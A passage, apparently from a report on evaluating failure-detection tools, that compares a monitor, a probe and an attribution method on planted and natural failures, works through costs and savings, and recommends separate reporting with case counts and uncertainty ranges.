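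The attribution method may still help to locate causes. It found 21 of the 60 natural causes, including 9 that the monitor missed, while the monitor found 30. Each month, the monitor's first guess would be wrong for about 40 of the 80 failures it detects, and the attribution method would find the cause of about 12 of those 40. If checking the attribution method's guess costs $10 and finding a cause saves $100 of investigation, the company would spend $440 to save $1,200.

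The company should report the planted and natural results separately, with the number of cases behind each rate. It should also describe how it found the natural failures, which cases each tool couldn't process, the settings and training data, and the assumed prices and failure rate. Viola recommends publishing the full score tables and naming the decision they are meant to support. None of the evaluations in that study did this in full.

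The report should also give a range for the savings. With 60 natural failures, the monitor's 20-point lead over the original probe could plausibly be from 5 to 35 points, which would save between about $4,000 and $19,000 a month. This range doesn't account for uncertainty in the false-alarm and failure rates. Staff should also know that only 80 of the monitor's 278 monthly alarms, or 29%, would be real failures.
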